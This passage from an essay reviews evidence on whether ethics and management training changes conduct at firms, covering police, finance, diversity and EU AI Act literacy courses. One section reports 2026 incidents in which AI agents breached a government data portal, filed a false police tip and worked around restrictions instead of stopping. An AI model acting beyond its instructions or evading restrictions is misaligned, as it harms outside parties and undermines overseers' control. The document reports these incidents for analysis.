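| Length of follow-up | Two years | 20 months for officers, 32 for district records | Eight months |
| Measure of conduct | Misconduct that employees said they had seen | A coin game, and traffic cases by district | Clicks recorded by software |
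| Untrained comparison group | None | 11 districts | About 3,950 employees |
| Support from superiors | Unclear how much it contributed | Strong at the top, doubtful on the road | Official policy, but no penalty for clicking |

Researchers found smaller effects when they measured conduct at work more reliably. Employees' impressions of the bank improved for years, the Ghanaian court figures improved for a few months, and the hospital system's click rate improved by less than two points. The amount of training may explain some of this, since two days of role play can achieve more than ten seconds on a web page. But the bank's results lasted longest after only a single session. The bank was also the only case without a control group, so something else probably explains part of its apparent success.

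The effects of training seem to fade at different speeds depending on what researchers measure. In earlier studies of security courses, the gains on quizzes had vanished after four or five months, and in one study after a single month. In Ghana, the officers' attitudes were still somewhat better after 20 months, long after the effect on traffic cases had gone. At the bank, by contrast, the official values faded while employees continued to report better behaviour.

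The bank and police results may differ because only the bank changed as an organization. If its managers began to take complaints seriously, employees had a reason to keep behaving well after they had forgotten the official values. A Ghanaian constable might still believe in the values of an Agent of Change but work for the same superiors as before. This explanation is speculative because the bank evidence comes from an uncontrolled survey and the police comparison relies on four control districts. It fits the finding that the ethics exam made less difference to investment advisers at firms where misconduct was common.

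The police training in Ghana also shows that approval from the top is not enough. The head of the police ordered officers to attend, signed their letters of commendation and let researchers into the stations, but this did not guarantee support from the sergeants who assigned constables their work the following week. Similarly, a company's chief executive may sincerely support the responsible-AI course while the sales director, who sets the insurance manager's bonus, presses the manager about a late refund agent.

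The hospital system's method would be easy to adapt to this problem. A firm could tell its managers that it will occasionally put a fictitious AI proposal with a serious fault through the approval process. The proposal might be for an agent that can make payments but has no test results. The firm could then train a random half of the managers and record who asks for the missing results. If the trained managers caught more of the faults in the first few months but not later, the firm would know how often to repeat the course. If they spotted the faults and approved the proposals anyway, the firm could ask the sales director whether managers are under pressure to approve them.

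## When teaching managers has changed firms, and when it has not

A chief executive can change pay, budgets and the rules everyone else works under, so teaching her might change the whole firm, while teaching a traffic constable or a nurse can mostly change only that person's conduct. Researchers have measured what happened to firms after three kinds of management teaching: business degrees, a short finance course and diversity training. Firms paid their workers less generously once a business graduate took charge, and the finance course changed how firms handled their cash. Diversity training on its own did little to change who held management jobs.

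### Business degrees and workers' pay

In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) followed about 1,300 listed American firms and 2,366 mostly private Danish firms before and after each appointed its first chief executive with a business-school degree. They compared these firms with others that never had a business graduate in charge, and adjusted for yearly changes common to firms of the same size, industry and region.

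| Outcome, relative to comparison firms | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per worker after five years | −6.2% | −2.6% |
| Workers' share of value added after five years | −5 points | −3.4 points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Output, employment and investment | No detectable change | No detectable change |

After American firms appointed a business graduate to run them, pay grew more slowly than at comparable firms, though it was not usually cut, and shareholders received more. The American figure for workers' share is the least reliable in the table, because that share was already gradually falling before the appointments.

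Danish exporters show how this happened. When foreign demand for a firm's products rose, its profits rose too, whoever was in charge. A 10% rise in profit per worker raised wages by about 1.1% under chief executives without a business degree, but did not raise them under business graduates. When foreign demand fell, neither group cut wages, presumably because workers resist pay cuts.

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to business schools spreading the ideas that managers should maximise shareholder value and that good firms are lean. American firms emphasised both ideas more in their annual reports after a business graduate took over. In Denmark, earnings per worker fell by 3.6% under managers who got their degrees after 1980, when the idea of maximising shareholder value became more widespread, compared with 1.1% under those who graduated earlier.

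A board that already wants to hold down wages may hire a business graduate to do it, in which case lower pay would reflect the board's plan rather than the effect of the degree. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked separately at appointments that followed a chief executive's retirement or, in Denmark, death, and found similar results. The board still chooses the successor in these cases, and in the United States, boards with more business graduates among their outside directors were much more likely to choose another one. But pay at their firms had followed the same path as at other firms until the old chief executive retired. A board could have been waiting for the retirement to hold down wages, but the researchers point out that it would then be choosing business graduates because they are better at doing so.

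It is less certain that business schools made these managers less likely to share profits with workers. People who are already unlikely to do so may be drawn to business degrees. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) tried to separate the two explanations by using the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree. They concluded that the education was responsible. The 2025 version leaves the question to a companion paper. Danish managers with economics or engineering degrees did not have the same effect on pay, so the effect is unlikely to be common to all ambitious graduates.

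### A finance course in Mozambique

A randomised trial in Mozambique avoids this problem. Custódio, Mendes and Metzger (*The Impact of Financial Education of Executives on Financial Practices*, 2021) invited 577 medium and large companies to send their top managers to a free 18-hour course, similar to the core finance course in an MBA. Ninety-three firms applied. A lottery gave 45 of them places for May 2017, and the other 48 had to wait until late 2018 or 2019.

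One module covered working capital, roughly the money a firm has tied up in unpaid invoices and stock. Managers learned they could free some of this money by collecting debts sooner and holding less stock. Firms in the first group then cut the time customers took to pay by about 60 days compared with firms still waiting for the course. Some hired staff to chase late payers.

In the published version, Custódio, Mendes and Metzger (2025) report that working capital fell by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations and that firms put the cash this freed up into long-term investment. *CEOs Took a Finance Course and Their Firms Got More Profitable*, a summary from the Swedish House of Finance, the research centre where two of the three researchers work, reports that return on assets rose by 14 to 23 percentage points while sales stayed about the same.

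The firms did much less on the three other subjects the course covered. The table compares what managers intended at the end of the course with what they reported 15 months later.

| Practice | Intended a change (firms free to make one) | Reported a change (firms that answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Working capital | 73% | 31% |
| Managing financial risk | 70% | 8% |
| Mix of debt and owners' money | 48% | 12% |
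| Valuing investments | 42% | 12% |

Only two of the waiting firms reported any change. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people act on about half of their intentions. That is about right for working capital but much too high for financial risk. Managers had left the course almost as determined to change how they managed risk as how they collected debts, but then found that Mozambique's markets offered few products for hedging (insuring against changes in prices and exchange rates).

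Thirteen of the 34 firms in the first survey said they could not change their mix of debt and owners' money, in some cases because a parent company set the policy. In general, firms changed more when the managers who took the course had more power over financial decisions.

The Mozambique trial is the best evidence so far for the view that managers lack knowledge. Managers who took the course kept the same jobs, pay and powers, yet their firms changed. Those with no earlier training in finance gained most, although according to the Swedish House of Finance this was true only of those with at least a master's degree.

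The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 31% in the table represents about eight firms. By chance, the three largest companies in the trial were all in the waiting group, though leaving them out did not change the results. In 2021, Custódio and colleagues estimated that the average firm gained $1.13 million from faster collection and $0.98 million from holding less stock. The later summary gives $355,100 and $194,300 for the same two gains.

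Some firms may have overstated their own results, but for a subset the researchers also had figures from the accounting firm KPMG, which showed effects at least as large. The effects could also have come from new customers managers met in class. The researchers had held a networking afternoon for the waiting group to guard against this, and sales did not grow significantly faster in the trained firms. A more serious limitation is that 84% of the invited companies never applied, so the trial shows only what a course does for firms that want it. Those may not include firms that send their managers to an AI ethics course because a regulator expects it.

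### Diversity training and named responsibility

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Employers above a certain size must report to the government every year how many managers they have of each sex and race. The researchers combined these reports with a survey of when each workplace had introduced diversity training for managers, a diversity committee or full-time diversity staff. They then compared each workplace before and after it introduced these measures, adjusting for changes in its size, its workforce and the law.

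| Programme | White women among managers | Black women among managers | Black men among managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |

The first figure in each pair is the average when workplaces adopted the programme, and the second is the estimate with the programme in place. All the increases for committees and staff are statistically significant. For training, the only significant change is the small fall for Black women. Employers nevertheless preferred training. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered it, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

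Kalev and colleagues explain the gap with an idea from the sociologist Max Weber, that an organisation pursues a new goal only if it appoints someone to pursue it. If all managers share responsibility for diversity but it is nobody's main job, they will put their production and financial targets first. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Diversity Training Doesn't Work*, Kalev says the usual mistake is to think "the solution is just to reverse the cause". Prejudice may well keep women out of management, but a course on prejudice won't necessarily lead to more women becoming managers.

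Training did better where someone was responsible for results. In workplaces with a committee, diversity staff or an affirmative action plan (a plan with yearly hiring goals), the estimated effect of training on the log odds that a manager was a white woman was

−0.064 + 0.132 = 0.068,

which means that training raised the odds by about 7%. The −0.064 is the estimate for workplaces with none of these arrangements. For Black women and Black men, the arrangements made no reliable difference to the effect of training.

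Federal contractors and other employers show a similar contrast. Contractors must follow affirmative action rules and usually put a manager in charge of compliance. Among contractors, training raised the odds for white women by about 11% and for Black men by about 9%. Among other employers, it lowered the odds for white women by about 9% and for Black women by about 11%.

Nobody assigned these programmes at random, and a firm may appoint a diversity committee because a new boss has already decided to promote more women. Kalev and colleagues repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted each programme at some point, and checked for unusual changes in the two or three years before adoption. The results held up, but these checks would miss a boss who arrived, set up the committee and changed promotions in the same year.

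The courses may also have been poor. *Challenging Diversity Training Myths*, a review of 19 common claims about such training, disputes the claim that it simply does not work and concludes that most programmes have no grounding in theory. Poor design might explain the weak average effect, but it explains the contrast between contractors and other employers only if contractors bought better courses, and even a better-designed course may still need someone to follow it up.

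The share of women and Black people among managers is also hard for a course to change, because it moves only when managers leave, join or are promoted. A manager who treats her staff more fairly after training may have no vacancy to fill for two years. But committees and diversity staff did better on the same measure.

### Profit, power and someone to answer

At least three things could explain why the finance course and the business degrees were associated with changes in firms and diversity training was not. The table lists them, with the hostile-email test from the insurance example in the last row.

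| Lesson | Does it pay the firm? | Can the manager act on it alone? | Who answers if nothing happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect debts sooner | Yes, within months | Usually | The executives, through the accounts |
| Share less of the profit with workers | Yes | The chief executive largely can | The chief executive, to the board |
| Promote more women and Black staff | Unclear, and slowly if so | Only for her own vacancies | Nobody, unless the firm names someone |
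| Delay an AI agent until it passes a test | Sometimes | Rarely, below the top | Often nobody |

Comparing the studies with one another is a weak test of these explanations, because the studies also differ in who received the teaching, how long it lasted and what the researchers measured. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

The evidence on whether managers' power matters comes mainly from Mozambique, where a group of managers took one course and made the most changes in areas where they were free to act. The comparison was not random, and collecting debts, where they had more freedom, may simply be easier than changing how a firm borrows. The best evidence on responsibility is that diversity training worked better in firms that had made someone responsible for results.

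Profit seems the most obvious of the three explanations, but none of the researchers tested it separately. It can't be essential, because diversity committees and staff changed who became a manager without any clear promise of higher earnings. A firm can apparently be made to pursue an unprofitable goal if it gives someone the job of pursuing it. None of the three studies contains a case where teaching alone changed a firm against its financial interest.

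### Lessons that delay or limit an AI system

Whether a delay pays depends on who would bear the harm. Suppose that testing the refund agent for a month costs the insurance company $40,000. If the agent has a serious fault that nobody finds, thieves will take $200,000 from the company, and customers will lose another $300,000 that the company never has to repay. The chance of such a fault is 10%, and the test would certainly find it. The expected savings from the test are then

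for the company: 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000;

for the company and its customers: 0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000.

The test's total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost, but the benefit to the company alone does not. An executive who fully understands the risk and cares only about profit will therefore launch the agent without testing it.

If the true chance of a fault is 30% and the executive learns this on a course, the company's expected saving rises to $60,000, which is more than the delay costs. This lesson resembles the one about unpaid invoices, and the Mozambique trial suggests that an executive with the power to act on it might well do so. AI ethics courses should therefore be most likely to change how firms handle faults that cost the firm itself money, such as fraud, leaked trade secrets or an agent that gives away refunds. They will probably do less about harm to people who cannot make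 the firm pay. A law that made the company repay its customers would change this calculation without any teaching, since the expected saving would then be $50,000 even at a 10% risk.

The insurance manager also cannot order the delay herself. Her chief executive can, which is an argument for teaching the people at the top first. But many of them have business degrees. By 2016, 55% of employees at the listed American companies in Acemoglu and colleagues' sample worked under a business graduate. Two days on responsible AI may have little effect on an executive whose much longer business degree taught them to put shareholders first. However, the business graduates did not cut research spending or costs other than labour, so the study gives no reason to think they would cut spending on AI tests.

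Even a willing chief executive needs the means to act. The managers in Mozambique who intended to manage financial risk but found no hedging products are probably the closest match in these studies to a manager who leaves an AI course determined to test every agent. If her firm has nobody who can write hostile emails and read the results, or if the supplier won't allow the test, she may also be unable to carry out her plan.

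For harm that falls on outsiders, the diversity results suggest making a person or committee responsible for it before training managers. That person or committee would need more than a title. American rules required the person in charge of a contractor's affirmative action plan to have authority, resources and access to top management. Employers also had to send the government a count of their managers every year, which gave diversity committees a figure to explain. An AI risk committee would have no such figure until the firm began recording which systems had gone live without a test.

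## AI ethics courses for executives: content, legal demand and evaluation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required firms in the European Union to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI. This gives a firm a reason to pay for a course even if nobody there is worried about AI. Article 4 prescribes no curriculum, minimum length or exam, so a 90-minute online certificate and a five-session discussion group may both count. The EU weakened the requirement in July 2026, and the Act has never set a specific fine for ignoring it.

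### Who has to learn

Under the Act, staff should acquire "AI literacy". The Act's first chapter, reproduced online in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition does not mention ethics, but the European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *AI Literacy*, encourages firms to include principles of ethics and governance in their training and lets them choose the format.

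The duty binds "providers", which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and "deployers", which use them at work. In the earlier example, the insurance company would be the deployer of its refund agent, and the supplier would be the provider. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the duty applies regardless of a firm's size or industry. It also applies to firms based outside the EU if people use their AI systems' output inside it, so an American insurer whose agent answers customers in Ireland would have the duty too.

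It is less clear whether the duty extends to executives. The European Commission describes it as covering anyone in the organisation "directly dealing with an AI system". The insurance manager is almost certainly covered because her department would run the agent, but her chief executive, who approves the budget and never opens the software, may not be. One could argue from the definition that executives are covered, since an "informed deployment" depends on whoever decides to deploy. Still, a firm could plausibly comply by training its call-centre staff but not its board. That would be a pity, because in the Mozambique finance trial firms changed more when the managers who took the course had power over the decisions it covered.

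At a minimum, the European Commission expects a firm to make sure its staff know in general what AI is, how it works and which systems the firm uses. The firm should then consider whether it builds AI or only uses it, what could go wrong with its particular systems, and how much its staff already know. Employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements, for example, should learn that it can invent facts. Asking staff to read the supplier's instructions will often not be enough. Having a person check the AI system's work doesn't exempt a firm from the training either. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), a commentary on the Commission's answers, points out that these checkers need AI literacy more than others do, because they can't properly oversee a system they don't understand.

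### How the duty became weaker

Article 4 originally required firms to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* explains that the proposal would have replaced the duty with encouragement. Parliament instead voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for amendments that kept a legal requirement, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), reports that a compromise took effect on 27 July 2026.

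| Version of Article 4 | What a firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing compulsory |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |

The new text adds that firms need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, a strict duty would not suit every kind of firm and was a burden on smaller ones in particular. The preamble also gives as a reason that AI literacy should be "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". This fits poorly with the other reasons, because if firms already treated AI literacy as a strategic priority, a duty to ensure it would add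 little to their burden.

The original wording at least specified a result, learning, which is the second level of Kirkpatrick's scale, while the new wording specifies only an effort, which comes before the first level. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests. Nobody had defined what level was sufficient, and the European Commission had already told firms that they did not have to measure what their employees knew, so a firm could hardly fall short.

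There is a reasonable case for the new version of Article 4, because no employer can guarantee what 5,000 people have understood, and an employer required to do so would probably choose the easiest possible quiz. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a statement from a German platform that offers free courses, welcomes the change as pragmatic and stresses that firms must still act. But there is no good evidence that mandatory ethics hours for American accountants, a stronger requirement than either version of Article 4, improved their conduct.

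The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, its advisory body, to recommend common objectives. The Commission already had an online collection of AI literacy practices, with more than 40 entries from companies and public bodies, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. The collection will be of limited help to firms looking for a course that works. The Commission states that publishing a practice implies neither endorsement nor evaluation, and that copying one doesn't automatically put a firm in compliance.

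### Penalties for doing nothing

The AI Act sets three levels of fine for firms that build or use AI systems, according to the articles reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The highest, for prohibited uses of AI, is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The second, up to €15 million or 3%, is for breaching specific listed duties, including those of firms that use "high-risk" systems. The third is for giving the authorities misleading information. Article 4 is not listed under any of them.

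For an insurance company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems would be

0.03 × €2 billion = €60 million.

The Act sets no corresponding fine for a company that gives its staff no training. Cabral (2025), in a legal analysis written before the amendment, called it strange to create an obligation without a matching fine.

However, each country must set its own penalties for breaches of the Act, which may be fines, warnings or other measures. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules, have been responsible for enforcing Article 4 since August 2026. The European Commission expects any penalty to be proportionate, and thinks penalties are more likely if there is proof that poor training led to an incident. The Act creates no right to compensation, but someone harmed by an AI system may be able to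 sue under national law. The Bundesnetzagentur warns German firms that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if it causes harm.

The legal pressure is therefore stronger after training has failed to prevent a problem than while it still could. Like the American sentencing rules, this pressure gives a firm a reason to keep good records of its training.

A separate, stricter part of the Act requires firms that use high-risk systems to make sure the staff who handle them are sufficiently trained to oversee them, as the European Commission points out. This duty falls under Article 26, and breaching it can bring the 3% fine. But the Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which Lewis Silkin describes as its most consequential change. So by December 2026 firms had to follow the general training duty, which carried no European fine, but the high-risk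 training duty did not yet apply.

These differences may be useful to researchers. If one country fines firms for ignoring Article 4 and its neighbour only warns them, similar firms on either side of the border will have different reasons to train their staff. Countries must report the fines they issue under the Act to the Commission every year, which would show where firms faced a real threat of being fined. Researchers would still need to know what the firms did with their AI systems, which no one is required to publish.

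### What the courses contain

At the cheap end of the market is a certificate from a German training company. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* advertises a course of about 90 minutes, from €9.90 per employee, that covers the basics and ends with a dated certificate anyone can verify by scanning a code. For a firm with 500 employees, the certificates would cost

500 × €9.90 = €4,950,

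and the course would take up 750 hours of working time. If an hour of an employee's time is worth €40, that is another €30,000. The firm's main expense is its employees' attention, so a course that wastes it is not cheap at any price.

The law does not require a certificate, and the European Commission and Bundesnetzagentur both tell firms that an internal record is enough. Provimedia's certificate is a convenience, and the company also gives some sensible advice, such as training people with riskier jobs in more depth and retraining staff when the tools change. Bundesnetzagentur suggests that firms record what the training covered, how long it took and who attended. The certificate covers this, but Bundesnetzagentur also suggests regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives, which the certificate does not cover.

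Three other courses ask much more of the people who take them, though their designers did not have executives mainly in mind.

*We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes a free public course from New York University that requires no mathematics, programming or homework. A small group meets for five 90-minute sessions, watching a short video in each and then discussing it. The facilitator does not need to be an expert. In the first session, participants write down a recipe for chicken noodle soup and argue about whose is best, which introduces the idea that the best algorithm depends on who is judging it and what they value. Later they try out a fictional company's hiring system that is deliberately discriminatory. In the last session they consider whether a child protection department should use software to predict which children are in danger.

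A three-hour workshop from CEA-Saclay, a French research centre, is closer to what a manager does at work. Prégent and Grinbaum designed it for engineers, policymakers, members of research ethics committees and students (*Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, 2026). After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven spend 90 minutes on a realistic case. They work through four tasks, which the insurance manager might complete as follows.

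1. She identifies what is worrying about the system, which in her case is that an agent reading strangers' emails can pay out money.
2. She links the worry to one of seven standard requirements, such as technical safety or human oversight.
3. She chooses measures from a list and defends her choice. She might propose a test with hostile emails and a lower limit on payments.
4. She looks for conflicts. If a person has to approve more of the payments, for instance, honest customers will wait longer for their money.

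Prégent and Grinbaum built the workshop around the third task because practitioners in a recent survey particularly struggled to turn ethical requirements into design measures. This complicates the argument over whether managers lack knowledge or authority, because a manager may know that an agent is risky and have the authority to delay it, but still not know what to ask the technicians to do. A beginners' version of the workshop leaves out the choice of measures. An executive with only an afternoon to spare might be offered that version and miss the part most likely to be useful at work.

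The last course is an online role-play. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Judgment Call, a workshop game that product teams in industry use to find ethical problems in a technology. Students first list everyone the technology might affect, including people it leaves out. Each student then gets a role combining one of those people with an ethical value and an attitude, and writes a review of the product in character. For the refund agent, a student might play an elderly customer who cares about fairness and gives the agent one star because it never understands her emails. The group then picks the most serious problems and proposes solutions.

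AI programs chair the discussion and take part in it, each with a different ethical outlook. Seo and colleagues added them because role-play takes a lot of time and skilled supervision. If the programs work well, a large firm could run the exercise for hundreds of managers at once.

| Course | Designed for | Time | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provimedia certificate | Employees in general | About 90 minutes | Online lesson on the basics |
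| We Are AI | The general public | Five sessions of 90 minutes | Short videos and group discussion |
| CEA-Saclay workshop | Engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students | Three hours | Choosing measures for a realistic case |
| Ethics Training Agents | Science and engineering undergraduates | About 75 minutes | Role-play with people and AI programs |

### What the evaluations measured

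Stoyanovich and colleagues asked participants in the New York course to rate their own understanding out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in the summer of 2023, and from 4.19 to 5.89 with a different group that autumn. Both groups were mainly librarians and other university staff.

Only 12 of the 15 people in the summer group and 18 of the 26 in the autumn group answered both surveys. Those who did not may have been busy, or they may have got less out of the course. If all eight of the missing people in the autumn group had gained nothing, the average gain for the whole group would have been roughly

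(18 × 1.70) ÷ 26 ≈ 1.2 points

instead of 1.7. So missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The bigger weakness is that participants marked themselves, although most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate, which at least suggests that they were not just being polite.

The course also produced a little incidental evidence about behaviour, the third level of Kirkpatrick's scheme. Two librarians from the summer group taught the autumn group, and Stoyanovich and colleagues report that others have since volunteered to lead further groups. Teaching the course takes more effort than answering a survey, but it doesn't show that participants handle AI systems more carefully. People who volunteer to teach are also likely to have been keen from the start.

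Seo and colleagues tried their role-play with 45 undergraduates and followed it with a survey and interviews. They conclude that it improved ethical sensitivity, roughly the ability to notice who a technology might harm and how. This belongs to the judgement step in the chain from course to firm, where the insurance manager sees that refunds are exposed, and is one step beyond what the librarians' ratings can show. But the students answered soon after discussing this kind of problem, so the survey can't show whether they would notice one at work. Seo and colleagues add that the East Asian setting may have affected the results.

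In early pilots of the French workshop, participants had trouble connecting the problems they had spotted with the standard requirements, even though this looks like the easy part. Prégent and Grinbaum also used the pilots to revise their list of measures. These findings are useful for teaching, but they provide little evidence about whether participants later chose better measures in their own jobs. Since the workshop asks participants to name specific measures, a researcher could return after six months and ask which of them exist.

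A firm can't directly compare the results of these courses because they were measured in different ways, through self-ratings, a survey of ethical sensitivity and trainers' observations. The participants were librarians, students and pilot groups rather than people who approve AI systems. The earlier evidence about teaching methods suggests that the workshop and the role-play have the most promising designs because participants practise making decisions, but that evidence comes from business students and scientists and doesn't cover AI.

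### Two incidents from 2026

These courses also have to keep up with what AI systems do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

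In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October, Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*) and The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

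Both incidents raise the same questions for a firm that uses agents. Can the agent do things nobody asked for, how would the firm find out, and who would tell the people affected? The table compares these questions with the courses' published outlines and examples, and with the content the Bundesnetzagentur suggests for German firms.

| | Agents that exceed their instructions | Finding out | Telling those affected |
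|---|---|---|---|
| We Are AI | Not among its main cases | Checking whether predictions are accurate | Not among its listed topics |
| CEA-Saclay workshop | Could come up under safety or human oversight | Audit logs and monitoring, as examples of trade-offs | A dilemma about a chatbot that might alert a third party |
| Ethics Training Agents | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the group's solutions | Students list the people affected |
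| Bundesnetzagentur's outline | Could come up under the specific risks of the firm's own systems | Not listed | Not listed |

The New York course is mostly about systems that make predictions or help people decide, such as hiring software. The usual worry about these systems is that they will treat someone unfairly while doing the job they were given. An AI agent can also carry out tasks it wasn't given, on a website that belongs to somebody else. Learning to ask whether the training data were biased is worthwhile, but it won't lead a manager to ask which websites the agent can reach.

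The French workshop comes closer on detection. Its examples of conflicts include audit logs, which make a system more accountable but can threaten privacy, and monitoring an AI model's written reasoning, which may create security problems. Its dilemma about telling others concerns a chatbot whose user is panicking and has asked for privacy. Participants discuss whether the chatbot should alert someone such as a parent or doctor. Reporting a user's crisis is less embarrassing for a firm than calling the police about its own agent's mistake, and embarrassment is a good part of why such calls are late.

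The role-play may be more relevant to these incidents than its designers intended. In its first stage, participants list who is affected indirectly or left out altogether. A team testing an AI agent could easily leave Australian patients and Philadelphia detectives off that list.

Teaching managers to give prompt notice of an incident will help only if the firm has found it. Suppose a firm takes 55 days to find a false police report in its AI agent's logs and another five to decide to give notice. A course that persuades managers to give notice immediately would save at most five days. To shorten the other 55, the firm needs an automatic alert or someone to read the logs, and a manager can order either one only if she knows it is needed.

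A course that concentrates on the law might make it seem acceptable not to report an incident. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A false tip that ends up as spam probably meets none of these conditions. If something similar happened in Europe, a manager who had learned the definition might conclude that she need not tell anyone, even though the police would want to know.

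Anthropic's staff are also unlikely to have needed a general introduction to AI, since they know far more about how agents fail than any graduate of a 90-minute course. Specific training might still help them, because an engineer can understand agents very well and not know who is supposed to contact a police department. But Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like the password manager that the phishing researchers recommended to hospitals, this protects outsiders whether or not staff remember their training.

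The insurance company could build its own exercise from the two incidents. In it, the refund agent flags an innocent customer for fraud and, without being asked, reports him to the police through their website. The managers have to work out how they would find out, who can switch the agent off, and who will call the customer and the police. The company could run the exercise unannounced on a working day, with a fake entry in the agent's log, and time how long it takes until someone picks up the phone.

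## Experiments that gave managers arguments and information about AI ethics

In two randomised experiments, people with management experience spent a few minutes reading an essay or a paragraph about the law and were then asked what they would do about AI systems. Neither experiment included a course. Warnings made the participants less willing to use AI, but that doesn't mean they would handle its risks well.

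### Two essays about biased algorithms

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, surveyed American adults with management experience, about 500 in each of two studies. Each manager played an executive in two cases. In one, a technology company was considering software that scores job applications, and about 71% of the people it recommended for technical jobs were men. In the other, a bank was considering software that assesses small-business loans. The software set interest rates about 0.032 percentage points higher for Black and Latino borrowers than for white borrowers, or $32 more a year on a loan of $100,000.

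Before the second case, a random third of the managers in the first study read a Fortune essay on why nobody can fully rid AI of bias. Another third read a Harvard Business Review essay on why a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces. The rest read nothing. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each essay changed the managers' answers compared with reading nothing.

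| Managers' answer | After the essay on unavoidable bias | After the essay comparing algorithms with people |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly they recommend the software | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| How positive its impact would be | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| How likely lawsuits or bad publicity are | +0.19 | −0.12 |
| How damaging these would be | +0.06 | −0.14 |

Only the −0.28 and the +0.24 are statistically significant at the 5% level. The gaps between the two groups of readers, 0.47 SD for recommendations and 0.31 SD for expected lawsuits, are more reliable, because chance would rarely produce gaps that large.

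Neither essay contained any facts about the software in the cases, so the managers changed their recommendations without learning anything about it. An AI ethics course could have the same effect. Managers might form opposite opinions of the same product depending on whether the lecturer stressed that bias is inevitable or that people are biased too.

Cowgill and colleagues link the fall in recommendations to fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. They point out that human judgements are harder to audit than an algorithm's, so a firm that returns to manual review may reduce its risk of being sued without reducing discrimination.

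The managers answered the questions again, this time assuming that a team would spend six months making the software fairer. This raised recommendations by about 0.27 SD, and the increase was just as large among managers who had read that bias is unavoidable. These managers still recommended the software less strongly than those who had read nothing did under the same assumption.

### Seeing the human record

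A manager needs to know what share of the qualified applicants are men, and whom the company's recruiters would have chosen, to interpret a figure like 71% men among the software's recommendations. If 80% of the qualified applicants are men, the software is recommending more women than their share, but if half are women, it is recommending far too few.

Cowgill and colleagues showed a random third of the managers how the existing human process performed. In both cases it was more biased than the software. According to the *Online Appendix for "The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism"*, seeing this record raised recommendations of the software by 0.65 standard deviations and lowered expected lawsuits by 0.43 standard deviations. The effect on recommendations was more than twice that of the essay on unavoidable bias. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average manager who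 saw the record recommended the software more strongly than about 74% of managers who were told nothing about the human process's performance.

Another third of the managers could see the record only by clicking on it. Some of the analyses provide weak evidence that those who had read about unavoidable bias were less interested in looking. That would be a bad side effect for an ethics course, because the record is what would let a manager judge the warning.

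### The same report with added mathematics

Critics of AI often say that its promoters use mathematics to make biased systems look objective. Cowgill and colleagues tested this in their second study by having managers read an expert's report either for or against the software. In some versions, the expert had a doctorate in physics, and the report was typeset like a scientific paper and included its claims in mathematical notation as well as in words. In others, the expert was a sociologist, and the report had the same words in an ordinary Word document.

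Managers who read a favourable report recommended the software much more strongly (by 1.1 SD) than those who read a critical one. The mathematics made no detectable difference to how strongly either group recommended it.

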